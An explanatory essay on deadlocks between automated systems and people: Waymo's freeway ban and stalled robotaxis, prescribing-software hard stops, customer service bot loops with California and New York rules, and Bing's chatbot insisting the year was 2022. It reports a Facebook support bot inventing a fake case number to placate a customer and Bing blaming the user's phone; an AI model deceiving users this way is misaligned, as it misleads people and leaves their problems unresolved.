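On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The main reason was construction zones. Three Waymos had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, the day before the traffic break. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the DMV saw a pattern that earlier corrective measures had not fixed.

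Waymo paused its freeway service in May. It then recalled nearly 3,900 cars over 13 incursions into freeway work zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. According to the recall notice, the software sometimes failed to recognize the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better sensors might help with the first problem, but the second is a conflict between goals inside the software. Freeway rides resumed in July.

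After the November ban, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. On November 19, it filed two more recalls covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, where eight incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent one.

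The other recall followed the May 8 crash and concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Waymo finished the software update for it on November 6, before the recall became public. The update addresses intersections, so it isn't evidence that the cars can now recognize a traffic break.

Waymo must show that it has corrected the problems before the ban is lifted. Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), said the ban was firmer than regulators' previous actions. It also gives Waymo a stronger reason to act than a notice would, because it makes airport trips much less convenient, and Koopman considers those trips a large part of the business.

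### Who should move a stalled car

At a San Francisco hearing on March 2 about the blackout, city officials said that removing Waymo's cars was not their job. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said police officers and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance", in testimony quoted by Futurism. Waymo's representatives accepted that the company relied on them too much. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, describes first responders in San Francisco and Austin as "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles.

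The blackout figures give this complaint only limited support. People had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times, and first responders directly handled at least two of those retrievals. Cars that nobody moved in time did more serious harm, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Waymo defends itself by citing its safety record. The company told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. More recently it has claimed 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Independent figures also suggest a good safety record, though less precisely. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Austin has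 logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, but few collisions.

This is a good argument for letting the cars operate. It has little bearing on blocked ambulances, because a car that delays one by 40 minutes without hitting anything isn't recorded as a crash. To compare the two kinds of harm, the public would need to know how often cars obstruct crews and for how long. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car, though it had published an approximate number of agents two weeks earlier.

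The company's account of individual events is also incomplete. It has called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with 11 closed-lane incidents in under six weeks that followed a recall for much the same problem. It gave its detailed account of the Austin shooting to city and state officials in confidence.

Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports wants companies to take their cars off the road until they can prove that the cars will stay out of emergency crews' way. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) quotes Lohr calling the blocking of an ambulance an "unacceptable operational failure". A total withdrawal could cause more deaths than it prevents if Waymo's crash figures are even roughly right. A narrower restriction, like the one on California's freeways, keeps most of the service running while the company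 fixes a known fault.

Emergency crews will still need to be able to move a car themselves, because they may be the only people close enough. But the company can reduce how often they have to by keeping enough agents and recovery crews for a citywide failure, and by withdrawing its cars early. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service in San Francisco as soon as its cars began having trouble, before hundreds more stops could block the streets.

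## A prescribing system that refuses a doctor's order

Hospital software can block a prescription that matches one of its rules about dangerous drugs. The doctor may have overlooked something in the patient's record, or may know that the patient needs the drug despite the risk. A driverless car should always make way for an ambulance, but software that always yielded to doctors would prevent few errors. If it never yielded, some patients would not get treatment they need.

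### How alerts work

A doctor who prescribes electronically enters the drug and dose in the patient's record. The software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function, and shows an alert if a rule applies. A soft stop lets the doctor go ahead, sometimes after choosing a reason from a list. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor meets a condition, such as getting a pharmacist's approval.

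About 6 to 8% of orders trigger an alert, according to a Yale University review described in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where alerts interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of their time. That is just under five seconds per alert on average, which is too short to check a patient's history.

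### Why doctors override most alerts

Doctors override an alert when they go ahead with the order anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. For alerts about drug interactions, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) gives a pooled rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives 79.8%, but individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so an average is a poor guide to the rate at any particular hospital.

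Many of these overrides were good decisions. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists and doctors checked overrides against guidelines and patients' records and judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. For interaction alerts, the range was 0 to 95%. In one of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of interaction alerts. The reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the interaction overrides. A high override rate can mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings or that the software is producing bad ones.

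The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop paying attention. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alerts can make overriding a habit, so doctors also miss the true ones. But researchers rarely measure fatigue itself. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure it. They argue that fatigued doctors would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate, so different rates suggest that doctors are judging the alerts, sometimes wrongly.

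*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* supports this view. It covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts if the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and 96% if not. They were evidently considering the patient's earlier use, which the alert rule did not take into account. It is less certain that earlier use was a good reason to reject an alert, since a patient who has tolerated a drug once may still come to harm later.

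### A nearly hard stop in Philadelphia

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned doctors who prescribed the two together, but some doctors kept prescribing them. In August 2006, a randomized trial of a stronger measure began at two of the university's hospitals (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

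The researchers randomized clinicians rather than patients. Of the 1,971 in the analysis, 1,872 were resident physicians and 99 were nurse practitioners. The 985 in the intervention group got a pop-up that blocked any order that would combine the two drugs. The other 986 saw no pop-up, and pharmacists continued to phone them.

The pop-up described combining warfarin with the antibiotic as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. It told doctors ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, and doctors whose patients urgently needed the antibiotic to call the pharmacy. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could also bypass it without calling, by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection. The message did not mention this option, and clinicians used it only seven times.

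The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not re-order the drug within ten minutes. The table combines their results with the breakdown in HealthExec's *AIM Feature*.

| | Pop-up group | Phone call group |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered the alert, or would have | 194 | 148 |
| Not re-ordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Warfarin re-ordered | 78 | 121 |
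| Antibiotic re-ordered | 5 | 2 |
| Both re-ordered together | 0 | 5 |

Clinicians shown the pop-up repeated 42.8% of orders, against 86.5% in the comparison group. This is a large effect, with the share of repeated orders about half as large. Strom and Schinnar say that the pop-up made clinicians 88% less likely to re-order, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

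The ten-minute limit makes both percentages harder to interpret. A pharmacist who took 15 minutes to reach a doctor may still have changed the prescription, but that change did not count toward the phone call group's percentage. In the pop-up group, some of the 78 repeat orders for warfarin may have come from clinicians who had followed the instructions and stopped the antibiotic first. Others who seemed to comply may have re-ordered later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted repeat orders for up to 48 hours, because many physicians who at first accepted an alert prescribed the same drug again.

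### Why the trial ended early

The university's ethics board had been so sure the pop-up would work that it hesitated to approve the trial, thinking it might be unethical to withhold the pop-up from the control group. It eventually agreed, on condition that the researchers check for harm every month. The researchers found four patients in the pop-up group whose treatment was delayed or missed. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and one by three days.

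The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board nevertheless considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial, which ended in February 2007 after about six months.

These delays look like mutual waiting, because the software held each order until somebody acted, and for days nobody did what was needed. The doctor could leave the screen and see other patients, so the risk fell on a patient who had no part in the exchange. The message's only instruction was to stop the antibiotic, which did not help if a patient needed to stay on it and start warfarin.

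The researchers could not establish whether the pop-up did more good than harm. They had not reviewed the records of patients who went on to receive both drugs, so they could not compare the four delays with any bleeding the pop-up prevented. After the trial, the hospitals relied on calls from pharmacists. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs. Sometimes there was good reason, it said, as with some HIV patients.

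### Four designs compared

| Design | If the alert is right | If the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft stop | Prevents the error only if the doctor reads the alert and changes the order | Treatment goes ahead after a few seconds |
| Hard stop with no way past it on the screen | Prevents the error unless the doctor finds a workaround | Treatment waits until somebody else removes the block |
| Stop that opens when the doctor gives a reason | The doctor may notice the mistake while writing, or may enter anything | Treatment goes ahead after a short delay, and the record shows why |
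| Stop that passes the decision to a pharmacist | The pharmacist can catch the error and suggest another drug | Treatment waits for the pharmacist, unless the order stands in the meantime |

A hospital has pharmacists who can settle a dispute, whereas someone whose request a chat assistant refuses can usually only ask again. The safety of a handoff to a pharmacist depends on who has to call and whether the order stands until then. In the phone call group, the pharmacist had to call and the order stood, so a missed call could mean the patient got both drugs. In the pop-up group, the doctor had to call and the order was blocked, so a forgotten call could leave the patient without a necessary drug. The pop-up would probably have been safer if the software had also sent every blocked order to the pharmacy, so that treatment did not depend on the doctor remembering to call.

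A stop that doctors can override by entering a reason avoids this wait, but it accepts bad reasons as well as good ones. TechTarget mentions a study in which clinicians seemed to enter false data to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. In another, many took the fastest way through a compulsory pain assessment, even if that made the record inaccurate. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese hospital that required a password for overrides rather than a reason. Like a reason, a password makes overriding less convenient, but it gives a pharmacist nothing to check.

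### How often the alert has to be right

The best design depends partly on how many of its alerts are correct. Suppose the software raises 100 alerts, of which a share *p* concern real errors. A hard stop blocks every flagged order. A stop that prompts the doctor for a reason prevents 60% of the errors and delays 10% of the orders that patients need. A soft stop prevents 20% of the errors and delays no orders. These rates are invented, although the 20% is close to the share of drug-interaction alerts that doctors accept.

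| Correct alerts | Hard stop | Reason required | Soft stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 90 errors prevented, 10 treatments delayed | 54 prevented, 1 delayed | 18 prevented, 0 delayed |
| 50 of 100 | 50 prevented, 50 delayed | 30 prevented, 5 delayed | 10 prevented, 0 delayed |
| 10 of 100 | 10 prevented, 90 delayed | 6 prevented, 9 delayed | 2 prevented, 0 delayed |

If an error and a delay do equal harm, the hard stop is best in the top row, the stop that asks for a reason in the middle row, and the soft stop in the bottom row. More generally, let *E* be the harm from an error and *D* the harm from a delay. Compared with asking for a reason, the hard stop prevents another 40% of the errors and delays another 90% of the necessary treatments. It is therefore the better choice only if

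0.4*pE* > 0.9(1 − *p*)*D*

If an error and a delay are equally harmful, *p* has to be above about 69%. If an error is three times as harmful as a delay, the threshold falls to 43%. A hard stop therefore suits an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, when the patient is pregnant. The alert is almost always right, an error would be very harmful, and acne treatment can wait.

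Few alerts are that reliable. In an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues that Poly and colleagues included, doctors overrode 91.9% of interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 82% of those overrides appropriate. If every alert had been a hard stop, at least 75% of them would have blocked an order that the reviewers considered reasonable. Some of the alerts may still have been useful, for example by prompting the doctor to monitor the patient more closely, but that supports using a soft stop rather than a hard one.

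The example also assumes that doctors behave the same way in all three rows. But doctors who see mostly false alerts will probably get used to typing any reason that gets them past the stop, which would make the bottom row worse.

### Later evidence on hard stops and written reasons

The Yale review, published in 2018, covered 32 articles on hard stops, but only four studies compared hard stops with soft ones. Three favored the hard stop, and the fourth, on renewing orders for patient restraints, found no difference. One comparison found that a hard stop saved significantly more money on duplicate laboratory tests, where blocking an order by mistake usually does little harm. None of the four compared how often the two designs led to adverse events, so the review can't resolve the problem that ended the Philadelphia trial.

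Asking for written reasons worked well in a trial with 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. According to Medical Xpress' *Effectiveness of behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016), the software asked some of them to explain in the patient's record why they were prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. They could still prescribe whatever they wanted. Over 18 months, their antibiotic prescribing for these infections fell from 23% of visits to 5%, while in the control practices it fell from 24% to 13%.

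The effect may not last without the prompt. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing increased after the interventions stopped. A smaller pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant link between written reasons and prescribing for infections that clearly did not need antibiotics.

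It is also unclear how much patients benefit when alerts change prescriptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, seven of them favorable, and most of the 69 did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covered only controlled studies of interaction alerts. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit or some harm.

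### Alerts that offer another order

An alert can also suggest a different drug, so that the doctor does not have to choose between the original order and nothing. In the Boston and Los Angeles trial, suggested alternatives had no statistically significant effect. Yet prescribing fell from 22% to 6% in the practices that received suggestions, almost as much as in those where doctors were asked for written reasons. Some practices had several interventions at once, so these raw figures can't separate their effects, but they give little reason to conclude that suggestions don't work.

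Even when a doctor accepts a suggestion, the patient may not get the drug. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that preselected an order for patients with high blood pressure and kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts and signed only about a third of the preselected orders they placed.

The strongest recent results come from four trials of prompts about antibiotics for hospital patients. The software estimated each patient's risk of a resistant infection from more than 60 variables. If a doctor ordered a broad antibiotic and the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a narrower one. Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, analyzed the 36,861 patients in these trials who had cancer, whose doctors might be especially reluctant to accept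 such advice. The intervention reduced use of the broad antibiotics by 17 to 27%, with no evidence of more transfers to intensive care or longer hospital stays.

If the risk estimates are accurate, the narrower antibiotic should be adequate for more than nine in ten of the patients for whom the prompt appears. If both kinds of prescribing error were equally harmful, a hard stop would then be the better choice, by the same reasoning as in the numerical example. But giving too narrow an antibiotic to someone with a resistant infection can be far worse than giving an unnecessarily broad one. If it were ten times as bad, a hard stop would do more harm than good even if 90% of its alerts were correct. The prompt was a soft stop, which doctors could override for any reason.

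The doctors in these trials also received education and feedback on their prescribing, so the prompt may account for only part of the reduction.

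## Customer service bots with no route to a person

Unlike a doctor, who can phone a pharmacist when software blocks a prescription, a customer whose complaint goes to a support bot may have nobody to phone, because the company installed the bot to take the calls. The customer can rephrase the complaint, start a new chat or give up, and often only giving up ends the exchange. New York City officials call these exchanges "doom loops".

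### How the loop forms

Suppose a shop charges a customer twice for one pair of shoes, and the customer types "I paid twice" to its support bot. The bot is an older kind that compares each message with a fixed list of topics, such as deliveries, returns and payment methods, and sends the stored answer for the closest match. The list has no entry for double charges, so the bot picks payment methods and explains how to add a card. The customer asks for one payment to be returned, but the bot matches this with returns and sends a label for posting the shoes. When the customer replies that the shoes are fine, the bot cancels the return and starts over without having addressed the double charge.

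When the bot matches a complaint wrongly, it keeps no record of the error and treats each rephrased complaint as a new request. The fourth message therefore has no better chance of being matched correctly than the first. This is mutual cancelling, since the customer rejects each answer and the bot discards each correction. The first wrong match would do little harm if the bot recorded it.

Newer bots built on language models keep track of the conversation, and most would understand the double charge at once. But if the company has not let the bot issue refunds or contact someone who can, the bot can only offer another explanation. A better model would not end this loop, because the bot would still lack the authority to fix the problem.

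Phone systems can also produce mutual waiting. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, describes an anonymous New Yorker who had missed a call from a pharmacy. The pharmacy needed information from the customer before it could fill a prescription, but to pass it on, the customer had to shout at an automated phone system for more than four minutes. The customer would have been happy with voicemail and didn't want a direct line to a person.

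### Why companies leave the loop in place

Srivastava, a partner at an Indian public policy firm, once spent 15 minutes in an insurer's voice menus while a relative was in the hospital, then gave up. Srivastava puts the cost of an AI interaction at about $0.50 and that of a human one at $6 or more. These are rough figures, but they are enough to show the incentive. If a bot answers first, solves a share *s* of the problems and passes the rest to staff, the average cost of a problem in dollars is

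0.5 + 6(1 − *s*)

This is less than $6 whenever the bot solves more than about 8% of the problems. A company can therefore give everyone a route to a person and still save money, as long as customers try the bot first. But it saves more without the route, because at $0.50 a chat, a customer would have to go around the loop 12 times to cost as much as one conversation with an employee, and most people would give up well before that. If a customer gives up on getting a refund, the company also keeps that money.

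This is hard to see from inside the company because, as Brinsa explains, the industry usually measures success by "containment", the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Suppose that out of 100 customers, the bot helps 40, staff help 30 and 30 give up. Containment is 70%, because customers who give up are counted along with those the bot helped. If the company then hides the button for reaching staff, and the 30 customers who would have used it give up, containment rises to 100% while the number of customers who get help falls from 70 to 40.

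A manager who never meant to wear anyone down would still call this a success if they looked only at containment. Brinsa adds that the burden falls unevenly, because someone with a free afternoon keeps trying after someone on a lunch break has given up.

### The case number that led nowhere

Daniel Fisk Bennett, a counselor and video creator in Washington State, needed to change the name on his Facebook page to his legal name so that Facebook could pay him. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported in 2026 that he had spent days messaging the company's support bot without making progress. After dozens of messages, he pressed for a call or email from a human and asked whether the bot was really escalating the problem. The bot replied that it was, told him to expect a response soon, and gave him a case number.

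Fisk Bennett became suspicious and asked the bot whether it had made up the ticket to satisfy him. "Yeah, kinda," it replied. "I generated a fake Case ID to play along." It then offered to try creating a real request.

The false handoff was worse than a refusal because the case number gave the customer a good reason to stop and wait instead of looking for another way to reach a person. If there was no ticket, the staff had nothing to respond to and did not know the customer was waiting, so the loop had turned into a deadlock in which each side was waiting for the other.

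The bot's admission is weak evidence too. Fisk Bennett's question suggested the answer, and a bot that produces a case number because the customer wants one may produce an admission for the same reason. Neither message shows what happened in Facebook's ticket system. But about a month after he first ran into the problem, his page still had the wrong name. The name changed while KIRO 7 was interviewing him. The timing may be a coincidence, though Fisk Bennett doubted it. Meta, which owns Facebook, did not respond to the station's three requests for comment.

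Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that the behavior was unsurprising. She said developers optimize chatbots to satisfy people, and by that measure a fake ticket number that satisfies the customer is a "fully valid solution". It would also raise the containment rate, because a customer who leaves to wait for a call has not reached an employee.

Jaques also suggested ways to reach a person, such as threatening to cancel or showing frustration, because companies probably use software that looks for both. If that is right, a calm customer stays stuck with the bot longer than an angry one. Customers will also learn to threaten to cancel when they don't intend to, much as some clinicians enter false data to get past a hard stop.

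### How common the problem is

Most people who use customer service bots benefit from them. KIRO 7 reports that in a survey of 20,000 people by Qualtrics, a data firm, nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit. That failure rate was nearly four times the rate for AI use in general.

A chatbot's success depends heavily on the type of problem. In support of its proposed rule, New York City cites a 2023 survey by Gartner, a research company, in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. By the formula above, with staff taking over the failures, the average cost would be about $3.02 for a return and $5.48 for a billing dispute. The survey is old for this technology, and current models would surely misinterpret fewer requests. But the gap between the two rates may last longer, because a return usually follows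 a fixed procedure, while in a billing dispute someone has to decide whether the company was wrong.

Citizens Advice, a British charity, looked at people who had trouble reaching a human at essential services such as banks and energy suppliers. According to Eastern Eye, 49% of them reported stress or frustration, 44% had delays in resolving the problem, 27% felt powerless and 14% gave up. Eastern Eye gives no sample size. The percentages cover only people who had trouble reaching a human, so they don't show what share of all customers gives up. Some of these people would also have had delays with a human adviser.

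In the charity's example of an incorrect energy bill, someone who can submit a meter reading online may correct the bill in under an hour, while someone without reliable internet access may need up to six weeks. Automation makes easy cases very fast, but people who can't use it wait longer if the company has cut its phone staff.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in a 2023 report on chatbots in consumer finance that bank customers could get stuck in repetitive exchanges with no way to reach a person. The Dutch consumer and data protection authorities issued a similar joint warning in October 2025, according to Srivastava. They said consumer law already required companies to make human contact available, and asked European legislators to write this into the planned Digital Fairness Act. If the Dutch authorities are right about the law, a general duty did not prevent the problem,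 which supports having rules that specify how customers can reach a person and how soon.

### California's 15 minutes

California now has such a rule, AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 28, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and customers whose account address is in California. During business hours, these companies must let customers ask for a human on every customer service channel, by an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request.

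The company must then make a "good faith effort" to connect the customer to an employee within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. Once the customer is connected, the company must make the same effort to keep each further wait within 15 minutes and the total wait within one hour. A bot may still answer first, as long as the company does not present it as human.

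The bill was originally stricter. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), its author, announced it in January with a five-minute limit. A later version, summarized in a California Assembly committee analysis, had the 15-minute limit but also required an estimate of the wait and a choice between text, email and phone. The final text requires neither.

The phrase "good faith effort" also weakens the 15-minute limit. A company makes this effort if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, even if a particular customer waits for 40 minutes, so the limit is closer to a staffing target than a guarantee. Unforeseen circumstances and emergencies excuse a company altogether.

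Hospitals are exempt for nearly all their dealings with patients, including billing. Credit reporting agencies are also exempt, as are telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules. Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

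The law would not have helped Fisk Bennett, who lives in Washington State. It probably would not cover a Californian with the same problem either, because its definition of services excludes any with a free option. People who depend on a free account for their income can lose money through a loop, but they do not count as paying customers to the company or under the law.

### New York City's proposal

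On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that focuses less on speed than on giving customers a visible way out. Companies would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system. A second provision, quoted in Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), would bar companies from advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that do not address their problem. It also covers irrelevant and erroneous answers, so it would apply to the double-charged customer with the return label.

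Under the third provision, the city would presume that a company with no route to a person was engaging in a deceptive and unconscionable practice unless the company showed otherwise, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) adds that customers would not have to justify asking for a person or go through further automated steps first.

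| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Any doing business in the city, except those under exclusive federal jurisdiction, such as airlines and national banks |
| Way out of the bot | A commonly understood command, menu choice or spoken request | A single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent" |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | None, but an estimate of the wait |
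| Records | No requirement | Logs of each interaction, kept for three years |
| Fines | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Signed, in force from January 1, 2027 | Proposed |

Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026) gave November 19 as the date of the public hearing, but Legal 500 later gave December 18. The rule was still a proposal on November 26, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

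If no employee is free or the line is unreasonably long, the company could offer alternatives such as opening hours, a phone number, an email address, or a message with a stated time for the reply. These differ in who has to act next. In the Philadelphia drug trial, some patients were treated late after the software blocked an order and left it to the doctor to call. A list of opening hours likewise leaves the next step to the customer, who may forget or be at work. With a callback, the company has to act, and the customer can tell if it doesn't.

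The city also wants to correct the measure that hides abandoned chats. Brinsa explains that at least once a year, companies would have to count the interactions they resolved without a transfer and those in which the customer had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would include the double-charged customer who tries again the next morning, but not one who gives up for good, whose chat a careless company could still record as resolved.

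Steven Fulop, who heads a New York business organization, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. The question is fair because the proposal relies on words such as "unreasonably". For many complaints, though, the company can check its own records to see whether it sent the refund or changed the name.

The proposal would also stop companies from escaping responsibility by blaming their technology. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. Under the same principle, a company whose bot invents a case number would be responsible for the time the customer wastes waiting.

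### The objection that a clock rushes calls

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a fixed limit would push employees to end calls early to reach the next person in line, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. This could happen if, for example, 60 customers an hour ask for a person and ten employees need 12 minutes a call. The employees can take only 50 calls an hour, so the line grows by ten an hour, and after an hour and a quarter new callers face a wait of more than 15 minutes.

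The company could tell its employees to finish each call in ten minutes, which would let them take all 60 calls. But if rushing leaves one call in five unresolved and those customers call again, demand rises to 75 calls an hour and the line grows faster than before. The company would then soon miss the limit anyway, unless the customers it failed gave up.

Adding two employees would solve the problem, and so would giving ten callers an hour appointments at a quieter time of day. The final law allows appointments, so it puts less pressure on employees than a strict time limit would. But an employee who needs 20 minutes to get an answer from another department still exceeds the limit for a single wait, and might prefer to guess and end the call.

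Other objections applied mainly to earlier versions. Reason Foundation's testimony, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), called the response times too rigid when the limit was still five minutes. A coalition letter from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) complained that the bill was not limited to paid services and left unclear which customers counted as Californian. Legislators settled both points in the companies' favor or at their request. The cost of extra staff is a more lasting objection. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that New York's proposal could raise prices, including for customers who never need a human.

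### What a good handoff carries over

Neither California's time limit nor New York's single step ensures that the employee knows anything about the problem. A customer who has spent an hour with a bot may have to start again from the beginning, and an employee who doesn't know what has already failed will probably try it again, perhaps starting with a return label. The Lion Air handover had a similar gap. The captain handed over the controls without saying how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer then trimmed too little.

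The employee needs the customer's verified identity, the history of the exchange, and a note of what the customer wants and which answers did not help. Some of this is already available. PYMNTS reports that a virtual agent from Genesys, which makes call center software, can verify a caller and pass the full history to a person. Verifying callers before the transfer also partly addresses the chamber's concern that dealing with accounts by phone creates security risks. With Salesforce's system, the employee opens the same console the AI used.

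An employee with callers waiting won't read a full chat history of dozens of messages, so a short summary is more useful. If a language model writes the summary, it may repeat the model's own mistakes, such as a reference to a ticket that doesn't exist. The software could show the customer the summary before the transfer, since the customer is most likely to notice an error.

The false case number has a fairly simple fix. The ticket system, not the language model, should generate the number, and the bot should display it only after the ticket system has stored the complaint. A confirmation email from the ticket system would let the customer check the number without relying on the bot.

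Companies also have to decide when to transfer the customer. Salesforce said in 2025 that its system could offer a human agent after a fixed period without a resolution, as well as when the customer asked for one. Like the limit of one activation on the redesigned 737 MAX, a fixed limit ends the loop even if the software never detects its mistake, and it is fairer than waiting until the customer sounds angry. Counting failed answers might work better than counting minutes, because a slow typist may need more time even when the conversation is going well.

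Pricing may matter as much as design. Zendesk, another maker of support software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS. This makes transfers cheaper for Zendesk's business clients. It also gives Zendesk a reason to want the bot to finish conversations, so clients still have to check whether the bot solved the problem.

Finally, the employee needs the power to act. Levitin questions whether human representatives will solve problems if they have to follow a script or lack authority, and Brinsa describes an employee who takes the complaint but can't reverse the charge or reach anyone who can. Reaching such an employee would leave the customer with the shoes still stuck. The logs New York wants would record whether the customer was offered a transfer, used it, and reached a person, a line or some other contact, but not whether anyone returned the second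 payment.

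## Chat assistants and users who keep repeating themselves

A customer service bot can pass a complaint to an employee if the company allows it, but a general chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually has nobody to pass a dispute to. If the user disputes an answer or the assistant declines a request, the user can keep typing the same thing and getting the same reply until one of them tries something different.

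A dispute about a fact usually has a right answer, so one side should eventually change its position. When an assistant declines a request, however, the user may fully understand the assistant's position and still want what it won't provide.

### Bing and the year 2022

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Within about a week, a user asked it when the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, describes the exchange from screenshots. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because its release date was December 16, 2022. It correctly gave the date as February 12, 2023, but said this was before December 16, 2022.

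When the user objected, the chatbot said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. The user pointed out that a phone calendar showed 2023, and the chatbot suggested the phone was malfunctioning or had the wrong settings. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*, the chatbot also suggested a virus, although it gave the correct date when asked directly.

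This was a conflict over knowledge, since both sides were trying to find a film time. But the missing fact was already in the conversation, so the user could not end the loop by repeating it. A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, and after several replies that gave the year as 2022, another reply giving that year was probably the most likely continuation.

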